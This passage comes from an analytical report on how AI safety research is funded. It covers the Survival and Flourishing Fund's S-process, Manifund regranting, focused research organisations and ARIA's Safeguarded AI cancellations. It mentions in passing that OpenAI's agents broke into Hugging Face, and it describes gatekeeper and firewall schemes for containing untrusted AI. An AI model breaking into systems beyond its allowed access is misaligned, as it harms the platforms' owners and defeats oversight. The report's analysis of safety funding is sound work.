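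The foundation used to put more investigation into larger grants. It can reasonably spend less time on the renewals for Redwood and Epoch, because it has watched both for years. It had no such record for Tsimerman's institute and could not build one in 12 days. Making the $10 million an initial grant helps, because the foundation can reassess the institute before giving more. Reassessing Resolution is harder, because its $108 million is guaranteed and it starts with no other funder.

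Fast growth on one donor's money also makes stopping harder. Kairos plans to double its staff again within six months, and if the foundation declined to renew its grant, most of those people could lose their jobs. If the foundation stopped funding Redwood, the public would also lose some independent scrutiny of AI companies. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Stan worries that such scrutiny increasingly depends on fortunes that rise and fall with the value of those companies. The foundation could reduce both risks by giving such groups a year's warning and a final grant, and by helping them find other donors while it still thinks well of them.

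## How can several people's judgements be combined into one set of grants?

At Coefficient Giving, a grant usually depends on one grantmaker and a colleague or two. Jaan Tallinn shares the decision more widely when he gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. For each round of grants, the fund recruits a group of evaluators who mostly work elsewhere and combines their judgements using the *S-process*, short for "simulation process". The S-process lets each evaluator direct a share of the money, whereas a committee would normally vote on each application or average its members' scores.

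### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) used six evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, in one funding round. Each evaluator started by drawing a curve for each application they had looked into, showing their estimate of the marginal value of money to that organisation at each level of funding. Most curves slope downward because organisations usually spend their first dollars on what they need most.

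An algorithm then goes through the evaluators in turn, each time giving a little of that evaluator's money to the organisation where their curve is highest, counting what the others have already given. The evaluators look at the resulting table of grants, vote on which organisations to discuss, argue about them and redraw their curves. They can keep changing the curves until the last meeting ends.

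Tallinn also draws curves, but for the evaluators. He might think the first million dollars given on one evaluator's advice will do more good than the first million given on another's, and that anyone's advice is worth less further down their list. His curves determine how much money each evaluator directs. He can also adjust the final amounts or fund something the process didn't recommend.

Suppose a funder has three $1 million grants to give. Evaluator 1 chooses who gets the first and third grants, and evaluator 2 chooses who gets the second. They value each organisation's first and second million as follows.

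| | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first million | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| A, second million | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| B, first million | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| B, second million | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| C, first million | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C, second million | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Evaluator 1 gives the first million to A. Evaluator 2 values A's second million at 7 and C's first at 10, so gives C a million. Evaluator 1 then gives A its second million. A ends up with two grants and C with one. Averaging the scores would also have given A two grants, but the third grant would have gone to B, which both evaluators think is fairly good.

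C gets funded because it has a champion. Whether that is a good result depends on why evaluator 1 gave it a zero. If evaluator 1 knows nothing about C's field, the zero is uninformative, and averaging would have wrongly counted it as a bad review. If evaluator 1 has seen C's method fail elsewhere, averaging would have been better. Evaluators can use the discussion stage to find out which is true.

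The real process now includes some averaging. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes adding a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone else's. If the funder in the example had a fourth million and let the simulated evaluator direct it, it would go to B (assuming A couldn't use a third million). In the 2025 round, the simulated evaluator directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million, or about a tenth, so the process still mostly favours champions.

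### How much one enthusiast can do

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists how much each group of evaluators gave to each organisation. Six people worked on the main track, three on a track about AI and freedom, and three on one about fairness. PIBBSS, which runs fellowships for safety researchers, received $1,002,000 from the freedom track and $12,000 from the main one. The simulated evaluator gave PIBBSS nothing and gave its largest grant, $676,000, to the research organisation FAR AI, which had received only $243,000 from all the human evaluators combined. Part of this contrast comes from the order in which the grants were decided, because an average evaluator has less reason to fund an organisation that others have already funded well.

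The funder's curves also mattered. The fund had expected the freedom track to direct $2–4 million, but its three evaluators directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the main track's six evaluators. Tallinn evidently valued the freedom track evaluators' advice, or the applications they liked, more than the organisers had predicted.

ARPA-E's directors also favoured proposals with a champion, with no detectable loss on short-term measures. But the optimiser's curse applies here too, because the most enthusiastic of several evaluators has probably overrated the project. The S-process limits the effect because evaluators have to rank a project above everything else they could fund, which is a stricter test than giving it a high score.

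Ranking doesn't stop a project that might do harm from being funded, because support from one evaluator is enough. Evaluators can publicly disendorse a grant, and the fund then marks it with an asterisk. In 2025 at least two evaluators disendorsed a grant to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, which still received a recommendation for $667,000.

Evaluators can also gain by hiding what they want. If evaluator 2 in the example instead valued C's first million at 8 and both evaluators were honest, A would still receive two grants and C one, which is worth 18 to evaluator 1. But if evaluator 1 pretended to prefer B and funded it first, evaluator 2 would choose A, and evaluator 1 could then give A its second million, an outcome worth 24 to evaluator 1. Mowshowitz (2026), who has been an evaluator in four rounds, accepts in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the system a little,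 but thinks the others would notice. That seems right for a dozen people who argue over each other's curves for months.

Because the curves extend beyond the money available, they can also show where additional money would go. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports the results of rerunning the algorithm with an extra $5 million and with an extra $15 million. The largest share of the $15 million, $1.21 million, would have gone to the evaluator METR. Other donors can use these results to find good organisations that are short of money. Coefficient Giving publishes nothing similar about its queue.

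### Giving people their own budgets

Manifund does without the algorithm. Under *regranting*, each person decides alone how to spend their budget, so a grant can go out within days.

Manifund looks for regrantors with good taste, enough time and early knowledge of new projects. Some are well known in AI safety, others are less connected people who seemed promising, and many of the best have worked at AI companies. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund's basic plan for 2026 was to give 10–15 people about $100,000 each at first, and more to those who made exciting grants. With $5 million, it would have given 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each.

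Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Tallinn's falling curves for his evaluators rest on the same idea. The argument holds if regrantors know about projects that the professional doesn't, and one of Manifund's examples fits well. In October 2023, Joel Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, to work for five weeks instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. A large foundation would be unlikely to spend one to three months on a grant that size.

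### What the Timaeus grant proves

Manifund's main evidence for its regranting program is an early grant to Timaeus, which Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch made together. Timaeus later joined Resolution, which then won a $160 million grant. Manifund calculated that its own $143,000 "stake" had grown 53-fold to $7.6 million. That is more than the $5.2 million total it had spent on regranting, so Manifund concluded that this one grant had paid for the whole program.

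The calculation comes from start-up investing, where an early investor can sell shares at the price later investors pay. Manifund has no shares to sell, so the $7.6 million measures only how highly Coefficient Giving values the merged organisation.

Manifund also chose the example after seeing how it turned out. Suppose that every new AI safety group, good or bad, has a 1% chance of becoming part of an organisation that receives an enormous grant. A program that made 200 grants to such groups at random would have an 87% chance of at least one such success. If one succeeded, the program could truthfully claim that a single grant had repaid the whole program.

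Manifund doesn't deserve all the credit for Timaeus's success either. In the second half of 2023, the S-process recommended $426,000 for Timaeus, about three times what the regrantors gave. If both funders take full credit for its later success, they count it twice. Manifund's money came first and may have let the team start months earlier, which is valuable, but Timaeus might well have existed without it.

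To judge regranting, an outsider would need to know the date and size of every grant, what the regrantor expected at the time, which projects regrantors turned down, and what other money each grantee received. Manifund's public dashboard of all its regrants provides part of this record, and few funders offer as much. With the full record, someone who didn't know which funder had backed which project could compare the results with, say, the Long-Term Future Fund's grants of similar size from the same year. Manifund asked Claude to rank its regrants and used six of the top eight in its list of successes. That is a sensible way to find successes, but it doesn't show how many grants achieved nothing.

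### From a committee to a platform

Until it closed, the Long-Term Future Fund was a committee of part-time managers. One manager investigated each application, and colleagues voted on it. Managers had a lot of freedom in how they investigated. When a reader of *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* asked how often managers roughly calculated a grant's value, the reply was that each manager decided for themselves.

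A single strong supporter has less influence on a committee like this than in the S-process. C's supporter would have had to persuade sceptical colleagues, and B might have won the vote. But much the same committee members see a grantee's later applications, so they can remember what it promised, whereas S-process evaluators change with each round.

Oliver Habryka, who had worked on both funds, opened the S-process to other donors in July 2026. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) announces a platform where several funders share one pool of applications and evaluators, with a round every three months. Funders rank evaluators, projects or both, and can withdraw before they lock in their amounts at the end. The Long-Term Future Fund signed up to contribute about $2 million to the first round. Habryka expected that round to distribute $15–25 million, but it distributed about $45 million.

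Lightcone Commons changes the payment rule so that when two people want to fund the same organisation, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. In the original example, if each evaluator has $1.5 million, they each pay half of A's first million, then evaluator 1 pays for A's second million and evaluator 2 pays for C. The grants are the same as before, but an evaluator who hides an interest in A now saves only half of its first million. This matters more among donors than among evaluators who all spend Tallinn's money. According to Lightcone Commons, charitable funders like to go last because, if others pay for the popular projects, they can spend their money on the ones that only they care about.

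### Time

An S-process round takes six to eight months. For the main 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund set a deadline of 22 April, planned to announce its recommendations in September and expected to pay by the end of the year. Organisations must reapply for each round. In the meantime, people whom Tallinn or the fund's advisers trust can make quick *speculation grants*, which usually arrive within a month of approval. An application almost always needs one before the evaluators will consider it, so these grants also work as a first filter.

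Lightcone Commons asks applicants four questions, lets them edit their answers at any time, and reuses applications from Manifund and other funders. For its first round, it promised decisions two months after the deadline. Unsuccessful applicants can stay in for the next round, which should save small teams a good deal of work.

Evaluators are short of time too. Mowshowitz's 2026 round had more than 200 applications after the filter, and the fund asked evaluators for about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours, as he has in every round, and still thought the process was "clearly breaking down". On Lightcone Commons, evaluators can ignore applications outside their field. This should improve their judgements, but if no evaluator knows an applicant's field, the application may get little more than a reading by the screening team.

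Evaluators on the platform earn 2% of the money that follows their advice, so one who directs $5 million earns $100,000. This fee pays for more careful work than someone would do as a 30-hour favour. But it also rewards the evaluators who are best at winning donors' trust, and donors can't yet check whether results justify that trust. Mowshowitz, who praises the platform, is one of its evaluators.

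### Conflicts of interest

Evaluators often know the applicants because they work in the same field. In the S-process, they declare their conflicts at the first meeting and vote on them. An evaluator with a conflict can answer questions about the organisation but can't direct money to it. Losing a supporter this way could cause an application to fail under a majority vote, but in the S-process one other enthusiastic evaluator is enough to fund it. In 2025, two main-track evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit. The institute received only $46,000 from the main track, but $1,561,000 from the freedom track.

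That seems a reasonable way to keep experts involved without letting them pay themselves. But two evaluators who each run an organisation could still trade favours by funding each other's organisations without breaking the rule, and nobody could easily tell this from honest admiration. Regranting has even less protection, since no second person has to approve a regrantor's choice. Manifund's main safeguard is that it publishes its grants.

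Lightcone Commons relies on openness among participants, so by default all funders and evaluators can see everyone's funding order. But evaluators may use pseudonyms, which makes it harder to notice that one of them has funded a friend. Habryka chooses all the evaluators who aren't brought in by a particular funder. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs the platform, takes a 3% fee and received a recommendation for $1.3 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. This matters to donors if an evaluator he chose recommends a grant to it.

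### No way to stop

None of these methods has a built-in way to stop a grant once it is made. The S-process algorithm can move money in seconds when an evaluator changes their mind, but only until the round closes. Nearly all the 2025 recommendations were for general support, so those grantees had no particular result they could fail to deliver. The fund offered $9.7 million of that round as matching pledges, which an organisation could claim only by raising money from other donors. This tests whether donors like the organisation, but gives little information about its research.

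An organisation therefore loses its funding when it fails to win the next round. This may happen because it disappointed people, or because its champion did not return as an evaluator. The new evaluators may not know what the champion hoped for, so they can't check whether it happened. Lightcone Commons plans to show them earlier evaluators' comments, which would help if the champions had written down what they expected.

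Quarterly rounds would also let evaluators pay in instalments and check a team's progress before each payment, much as ARPA-E does. They wouldn't have to do this, and with exploratory research it could push teams towards low-risk work, as early milestones can.

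## What is a focused research organisation, and how does it end?

A *focused research organisation* (FRO) is a non-profit start-up with a full-time team, one technical goal and an end date planned from the beginning. Its founders set it up to produce a public good, meaning something that anyone can use and that a company would struggle to charge for. Most organisations that ask Coefficient Giving or the S-process for money, by contrast, hope to carry on indefinitely, so their funders have to keep deciding whether to pay for another year.

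### The gap between a laboratory and a company

The idea of a focused research organisation came from people who wanted to map the brain's wiring. MIT (2025) traces it to Ed Boyden's MIT laboratory, where Adam Marblestone was a research scientist and Sam Rodriques a doctoral student. Rodriques described the idea in the last chapter of his 2019 thesis. Mapping a brain takes biologists, microscope engineers and programmers, all working on one system for years. Much of this work produces no papers, so it does little for an academic career. A company could hire the engineers, but it would have to sell the map, and the map does the most good if every neuroscientist can use it for free. In *Emerging Technology*, FAS (the Federation of American Scientists, a policy non-profit) argues that projects that suit neither academic nor commercial incentives often don't get done.

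Marblestone interviewed scientists in dozens of other fields in 2020 and found similar gaps. In 2021 he co-founded Convergent Research, a non-profit that launches FROs. According to Marblestone and Gamick's *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025), Convergent's founders look for projects that 10–30 full-time staff can finish in three to seven years with $20–50 million. An earlier definition, quoted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, allowed up to $100 million and included milestones such as improving the resolution of a measuring system tenfold.

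Marblestone and Gamick use DNA sequencing as their model of success. Over two decades the cost of reading a million letters of DNA fell from more than $5,000 to less than a penny, and biologists now use sequencing in ways its inventors never expected. They guess that science has 100 to 200 smaller gaps that an FRO could fill.

### How Convergent Research chooses

Convergent has raised almost $400 million from more than 30 donors for almost a dozen FROs, according to Convergent Research's *About us*. The donors include Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Convergent finds ideas and founders, then matches them with donors, rather than paying for FROs from its own budget.

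The ideas come from workshops, interviews with scientists and an open submission form. According to Convergent Research's *Get involved*, staff first read a proposal of a few pages, consult experts and check whether any donor in their network might be interested. The founders then write a long technical proposal with milestones and a plan for passing on the technology, and outside experts review it. A dull but important project could therefore fail for lack of donor interest before anyone has examined it in detail.

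Convergent turns down several common kinds of proposal, including requests for a bigger budget for a professor's existing research and projects that could raise venture capital. It also turns down groups of excellent researchers who would each follow their own ideas, because they wouldn't need one another. It discourages attempts to solve a field's biggest problem directly and prefers unglamorous tools that would help everyone else work on that problem. It has also ruled out three or four potential FROs because they might do too much harm.

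Marblestone says in FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs* (2025) that outside experts have reviewed all of Convergent's FROs, but he doesn't think a committee should design one. This resembles the practice at ARPA-E, where directors read the reviews before deciding for themselves.

### Milestones and supervision

Convergent at first copied DARPA by writing specific numerical milestones into its proposals, but Marblestone and Gamick found that nobody could forecast the right ones years ahead. They now advise teams to keep one fixed long-term aim, revise the nearer goals several times a year, and set a few go/no-go points that test whether the project's basic premise is true. The results of these tests could justify abandoning the project.

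This division is sensible because a go/no-go point on the premise can change the decision to continue, while a missed quarterly goal may only mean that the team learned something. The pilot was valuable in the earlier calculations because it could change that decision. The danger is that people change a target to save a project they like, which ARPA-E's records couldn't rule out.

Convergent's staff sit on FRO boards, where they hold teams to the most important milestones and can help replace executives or change strategy. But they also recruit the donors and help teams persuade them to accept changes of plan. At DARPA, an office director who is less attached to the project can overrule the program manager. An FRO's donors could provide a similar check if they paid in stages, and Convergent tells people giving $1 million or more that they can make a gift depend on progress. However, it also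 tries to secure as much of the budget as possible at the start, because raising money halfway through is hard for a fast-moving team, and this leaves donors with less power to stop the project.

Marblestone and Gamick want to be able to start some projects with just enough money to tackle the first obstacles, and to build a full FRO only if that goes well. This would restore much of the value of being able to stop early.

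### One team and one plan

DARPA often pays rival teams and keeps the best, whereas the donors to an FRO choose one team and one plan at the start. Suppose a funder can either give $30 million to an FRO with a 40% chance of success or give $10 million each to three rival teams. If the teams' chances are independent, funding the three teams is more likely to produce a success as long as each has at least a 16% chance, since 1 − 0.84³ ≈ 41%.

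Small teams could easily fall below 16% if the work needs chemists, engineers and programmers to build one machine together. If a team of eight can do the job, the FRO is probably the worse choice. Funding rival teams also makes a missed target easier to explain. If one of three teams misses a target that the others meet, the team is probably at fault, whereas the board of a lone FRO has to work out whether the team, the method or the target was wrong.

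An FRO can drop a failing method and keep the team. This is harder for an ARPA manager, because each team usually comes with its own method. But the people at an FRO who decide whether to switch methods are judging their own earlier choice.

### What the first FROs have delivered

E11 Bio and Cultivarium, the first two, started in 2021 and are near the end of their five-year lives. E11 Bio set out to make brain mapping a hundred times cheaper. Its technology, PRISM, labels brain cells with proteins so that software can trace them more reliably, and the team used it to map part of a mouse's hippocampus. E11 Bio released the technology and a dataset in October 2025. Later that year, Marblestone said only that the new methods "could help" make maps of whole mammalian brains affordable. Convergent's profile of E11 Bio still lists mapping whole brains as the goal, so the organisation has delivered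 useful tools but apparently not yet reached its main goal.

Cultivarium's founders, Henry Lee and Nili Ostrov, wanted to make neglected microbes as easy to study as *E. coli*. Lee had needed more than six years to do this for one species, and they wondered whether they could do it for others in weeks or days. McCarty reports in *Inside the Laboratory for Extraordinary Microbes* that by July 2024, about halfway through its life, Cultivarium had worked on 106 microbes. That is roughly one every nine days, though the team hadn't necessarily built a full set of genetic tools for each. It had also trained a model that predicts from a microbe's genome how to grow it. On families of microbes left out of its training data, the model was right about oxygen tolerance 92% of the time and about the best temperature 73% of the time.

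In 2024 the British charity Wellcome gave Cultivarium's founders a grant to extend the work to fungi and archaea, another group of microbes. Fierce Biotech put the new funding at $10 million. The grant shows that a large outside funder has confidence in the work, but adding new species also pushes back the point at which the project is finished.

The Lean FRO shows more clearly what happens to milestones over time. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. It already existed when the FRO began in August 2023 with a five-year mission to make it faster, easier to use and able to support itself. The FRO's first roadmap listed five measures of progress, without target figures: monthly users, university courses, software packages, the time to check a million lines of code, and the length of a Lean proof compared with the same proof in ordinary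 prose. The Lean proof was often more than 20 times longer.

After a year, the Lean FRO reported that all three measures of popularity had risen, with users up 49%, courses up 89% and packages up 372%. The two measures of the technology itself were inconclusive, because checking time proved harder to improve and the team decided that it couldn't calculate the length ratio reliably. Popularity also depended on events outside the FRO. In 2024, Google DeepMind used Lean for an AI system that reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which must have attracted users. The team had also planned to change how it counted packages, which may account for part of the rise in packages.

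The Lean FRO planned to end by becoming a foundation like those that look after Linux and the programming language Rust. This would suit Lean better than closing, because thousands of people have proofs that depend on someone maintaining it. The team has less than two years of its original five left, and its plan for September 2026 to February 2027 covers new software and three AI projects but not the foundation.

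Forest Neurotech built an ultrasound device for reading brain activity. Two of its co-founders, Norman and Aflalo, are also major figures in the work behind Merge Labs, a brain-interface start-up, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was joining the start-up's first funding round. Convergent counts commercial spin-outs as a good ending. But investors might have paid for the work anyway, in which case Convergent's own rules would have sent the founders to them. Most likely, investors became willing only after donors had paid for the riskiest years.

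### Has anyone stopped one early?

There seems to be no public record of an FRO closing early. Convergent Research's *Ecosystem* lists ten FROs and marks none as closed. That could mean Convergent chose well, or that nobody was willing to stop a weak FRO.

The lack of closures among the ten FROs could also be due to chance. ARPA-E ended between 6% and 11% of its projects early. If FROs faced the same odds, the probability of no closures among ten would be between 31% and 54%. Several of the ten are also too young to have reached a serious go/no-go point. Convergent could make the record more informative by publishing each FRO's original go/no-go points and what the board decided at each one.

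An FRO's planned end, like the fixed end of Coefficient Giving's experimental grants, can spare a funder from having to make a kill decision. But the first FROs have treated it more as a prompt to find their next source of money. Marblestone told FAS that a small number of FROs had already become new non-profits. Rodriques originally recommended that an FRO get five years of funding and then close or spin out, but he now thinks founders should fit the length to the mission. That makes sense for good projects, but for weak ones a flexible end date removes the one stopping rule that didn't depend on someone's willingness to end the project.

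### The missing comparison

Most of the evidence about FROs comes from the people who invented them. They can point to real products, including a 27-fold improvement in the cost-performance of protein analysis, but nobody has compared FROs with similar projects that took another form. There are about a dozen cases, in fields as different as astronomy and immunology. Rodriques calls the model "still an experiment", and Marblestone thinks people should judge FROs over a period closer to ten years.

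Convergent's method of choosing projects also makes it hard to compare funded proposals with unfunded ones. Proposals usually went unfunded because no donor wanted them, and donors may have had good reasons. If the funded projects did better, that might show only that donors can recognise a good team.

Governments could supply better evidence about FROs. In 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended long-term agreements with FROs, and later that year the US National Science Foundation announced Tech Labs, a pilot program of up to $1 billion to launch and expand independent research organisations. The full $1 billion would pay for 20 to 50 FROs at $20–50 million each, although the program may support other kinds of laboratory too. If an agency runs an open call and scores the applications, researchers could spend ten years following the winners and those that narrowly missed out.

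Rodriques expects federal money to be more predictable than the present system of matching projects with philanthropists. The Energy Department had cancelled hundreds of awards only weeks before he said this, which gives reason to doubt it. An FRO has no business beyond its one project, so losing a government award could close it before the work is finished.

Britain has moved faster on a smaller scale. A government scheme gave initial support to Bind Research, an FRO that studies proteins without a fixed shape. ARIA paid Convergent to run a six-month residency for founders, which drew nearly 100 applications and accepted five teams. In April, Convergent Research (2026) announced the first two FROs from the residency. Meridial maps connections in living brains, and Echo Labs works on ecological data.

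### Is any alignment problem ready for an FRO?

One of the five teams in the ARIA residency was working on hardware-enabled governance of AI, which means building controls or checks into the chips that AI systems run on. It was not one of the two teams that launched in April, but there were so few places that this doesn't show the idea was bad. The idea does suit a focused research organisation, because engineers can specify a chip that reports how someone is using it, build one, and pay other people to try to cheat it. Such chips would help governments enforce rules about AI, but they wouldn't make a model pursue what its users intend.

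Marblestone has also argued for a more indirect route to AI safety in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, an August 2025 essay he wrote with Andrew Payne, who leads E11 Bio. Convergent lists AI safety among the uses of E11 Bio's work. An FRO can measure the cost of a brain map, so the engineering goal is clear. But E11 Bio could meet every milestone and AI developers might still learn nothing from the map that helps them train a safer model.

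Lean has a shorter route to safety, since its users can prove that software does what its specification requires. A checker accepts or rejects the proof, which is a far clearer test than most alignment research has. Someone still has to write the specification. Programmers can do that for a program that encrypts messages, but nobody knows how to specify "does what its users intend".

Convergent's advice against attacking a field's biggest problem directly therefore applies strongly to alignment. An FRO that aimed to solve alignment would have no milestone that a board could check, though one that built a tool for alignment researchers might. IARPA's TrojAI program needed thousands of models with planted faults, which a university laboratory would have had little reason to build. A team of 20 engineers could plausibly produce a much larger and more realistic collection for today's models and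 keep it up to date. The team's donors could check how many models it had built, how many laboratories used them, and whether detectors that did well on them also caught faults that the team hadn't planted.

Even then, five years is a long time in AI. The Lean FRO has just switched from yearly to six-month plans because its field is changing too fast for yearly ones, and it has decided against building a long-requested debugging tool because AI agents are getting so good at finding bugs. Lean can cope with such changes because people will want to check proofs whatever happens. A tool built around the internals of one kind of model might be obsolete before it was finished, so a funder should ask whether researchers would still want the product if the leading models worked differently. The team building it would also have to hire AI engineers, and Marblestone and Gamick say FROs already struggle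 to compete with big technology companies when hiring for the best-paid roles.

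## What happened when British agencies funded AI safety research?

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which paid for the residency that produced Britain's newest FROs, has also put £59 million into an AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, runs a separate fund, the Alignment Project. ARIA gave one programme director a goal and a budget, while AISI invited researchers around the world to send in ideas. Both were choosing teams in the autumn of 2025, and both have since dropped plans they had announced.

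### The gatekeeper plan

ARIA published its plan for Safeguarded AI in early 2024. The first programme director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by davidad. He wanted people to be able to use very capable AI in places like power grids without having to trust it.

An arrangement that ARIA called a gatekeeper could be used to design a program that controls a power grid, for example. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid and a safety specification, such as a limit on the chance of a blackout. A more powerful AI, sealed off from the outside world, designs the controller and writes a proof that it meets the specification. A small, simple program checks the proof, and the controller goes into use only if it passes. A cautious backup takes over whenever the safety check fails. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, so a kind of storm that the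 engineers left out could still cause a blackout.

In the revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who now directs the program, recalls ARIA's political aim of using working demonstrations to persuade people that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*).

ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. The first, tooling, covered the languages, proof-checking software and interfaces that experts would need. The second, machine learning, would adapt leading AI models to write the mathematical models, reason about them, find proofs and train controllers. Teams in the third, applications, would use both in fields such as energy and clinical trials, and deliver products or real pilots by the end of 2027.

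These areas depended on each other. The machine learning team was to approve the tools' requirements and later maintain their code, and the applications teams needed its models. So ARIA had much more at stake in that team than the £18 million it planned to spend on it.

At ARIA, the programme director leads the review, selection and funding of projects, with discretion close to that of ARPA-E's directors. According to ARIA's April 2025 call for planning proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), internal and external experts give their views, and the director then has to justify the choices to colleagues. ARIA expects a good proposal to "spike", which means being outstanding on some criteria and weaker on others.

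### How ARIA stopped its machine learning area

ARIA planned to give the whole £18 million to one new non-profit. It first offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The main competition opened in June 2025 with a deadline of 1 October.

In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that for a year every leading AI model had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He had come to think that AI companies would soon supply many of the capabilities he had planned to pay for. He told Ammann, then the program's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably end up choosing no team. The technology officer raised the idea of stopping immediately.

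Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that he could do this so close to the deadline. He quickly agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved the idea on a call. ARIA published the interview on 28 November, but they probably made the decision around September, since the deadline was 1 October.

The speed came from having very few people to persuade. But the director had already lost faith in the grant and still planned to finish the competition until a less invested colleague suggested stopping. A funder could copy this with little effort by having someone outside each program regularly ask its director what they would stop if no process were under way.

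Dalrymple also had less to lose than most people who end a project, because the £18 million stayed in his program and went to tooling. A director who expected to lose almost a third of the budget might have found more reasons to continue. But nobody seems to have had to show that more tooling was a better use of the money than ARIA's other programs.

### What stopping early saved, and what it cost

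ARIA had committed at most £1 million to planning when it dropped the £18 million grant. The planning teams' results played no part in that decision, unlike the pilot's results in the earlier calculations. ARIA benefited from the months it spent waiting, during which AI models kept improving. If it had reached the same conclusion in mid-2026, it would have had to withdraw money from a new organisation whose staff had left other jobs to join it.

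No team had missed a target. The reason came from outside the program, and the program's progress reports might never have revealed the problem. Language models had similarly overtaken Joshua Elliott's software at DARPA, but ARIA spotted the risk before its project began.

Still, ARIA stopped before seeing some useful evidence. Its June call for the main competition, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), asked applicants to measure how well existing tools did each task and to predict how those measurements would change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. The answers would have helped show how much a dedicated team would add. Applicants had reason to exaggerate the gain, so if even they had predicted a small one, the case for stopping would have been much stronger.

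Dalrymple's reason also covers only part of what the grant was for. ARIA thought the technology could be dangerous in the wrong hands, so it wanted a non-profit with excellent security and an independent board to control it. Applicants could write up to 40 pages on how they would run the organisation and up to 10 on the research. AI companies may well supply the capability, but they won't set up an organisation like that to control it. Ammann's separate reason, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, is relevant to the organisation.

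Applicants lost work because of ARIA's flexibility. They had to write a proposal and show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if they won, and ideally include letters from people who had agreed to join them. Planning grants covered some of this work for a few teams, but the competition was open to everyone. Until mid-August, ARIA also accepted late planning proposals from teams that could win a meeting but no money. Those teams probably lost the most. Cancelling near the deadline spared them an interview but not much of the writing.

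ARIA had warned in April that it might fund nobody if it did not have enough confidence in any team, so applicants could reasonably have thought that a strong proposal would protect them. Teams could have judged the risk better if ARIA had said it would cancel the competition once ordinary AI models reached a stated level on certain tasks. The interview does not mention compensation or the number of teams preparing bids. No applicant seems to have published a reaction, but this is only weak evidence that they were content, since many may want to apply to ARIA again.

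### The second cancellation

In early 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of its applications area. It had intended that area to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to the program's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". ARIA had thought companies might hold back AI that could be used for both good and harm, which would have left room for gatekeepers as a safe way to use it. Once companies were selling general access, customers had much less need for gatekeepers.

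So ARIA abandoned a hypothesis about what companies would do. It did not learn whether a gatekeeper can keep a power grid safe, or whether one would be cheap enough to compete, because nobody had built the full system. ARIA did not name the models that led it to drop the hypothesis, so outsiders can't check exactly what falsified it.

ARIA let the first-phase projects finish and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. It had set aside £5.4 million for that phase, according to Funds for Companies' *ARIA Funding Call for Safeguarded AI (United Kingdom)*, a repost of the original call. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those supply chains.

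Dalrymple then became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director. Unlike many new managers at DARPA, she had helped run the program since before it began, so her appointment preserved her knowledge of it but did not bring in an outsider's fresh judgement.

### From gatekeepers to firewalls

The new plan focuses on tooling and cybersecurity. It builds on HACMS, a DARPA program that Kathleen Fisher led before she became ARIA's chief executive. HACMS used mathematical proofs to show that software was free of certain faults, and the software then withstood attacks when it ran on real systems, including a helicopter. Such proofs have always been slow to write for large systems, and ARIA hopes that AI can do most of the writing. Dalrymple's favoured test case was a firewall for the internet connections that now control power grids and water systems.

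According to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA invites proposals all year and reviews them every quarter. The chosen teams build software in eight-week cycles, while a separate partner attacks it. ARIA can learn quickly from this, as IARPA did from its independent tests, because each attack either succeeds or fails.

But it has made the program easier to measure by moving it away from alignment. A verified firewall might keep out a badly behaved AI system, but it doesn't make any AI system do what its users intend. The program now partly depends on other people solving alignment, and Ammann lists as an open question whether developers' alignment methods will keep leading models "reasonably steerable through 2030".

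For tooling, now the main focus, ARIA (2025) offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams to build the software and interfaces, with a formal go/no-go decision after 12 months. ARIA does not seem to have published the outcome.

ARIA also funds 22 theory projects, according to its list of funded teams, *Safeguarded AI*. It wants them to produce a single definition of the languages that the tools will use. At least nine have titles drawn from category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, and Ammann calls this approach a bet. If category theory proves a poor basis for practical tools, many of these projects will lose much of their value together.

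### The Alignment Project

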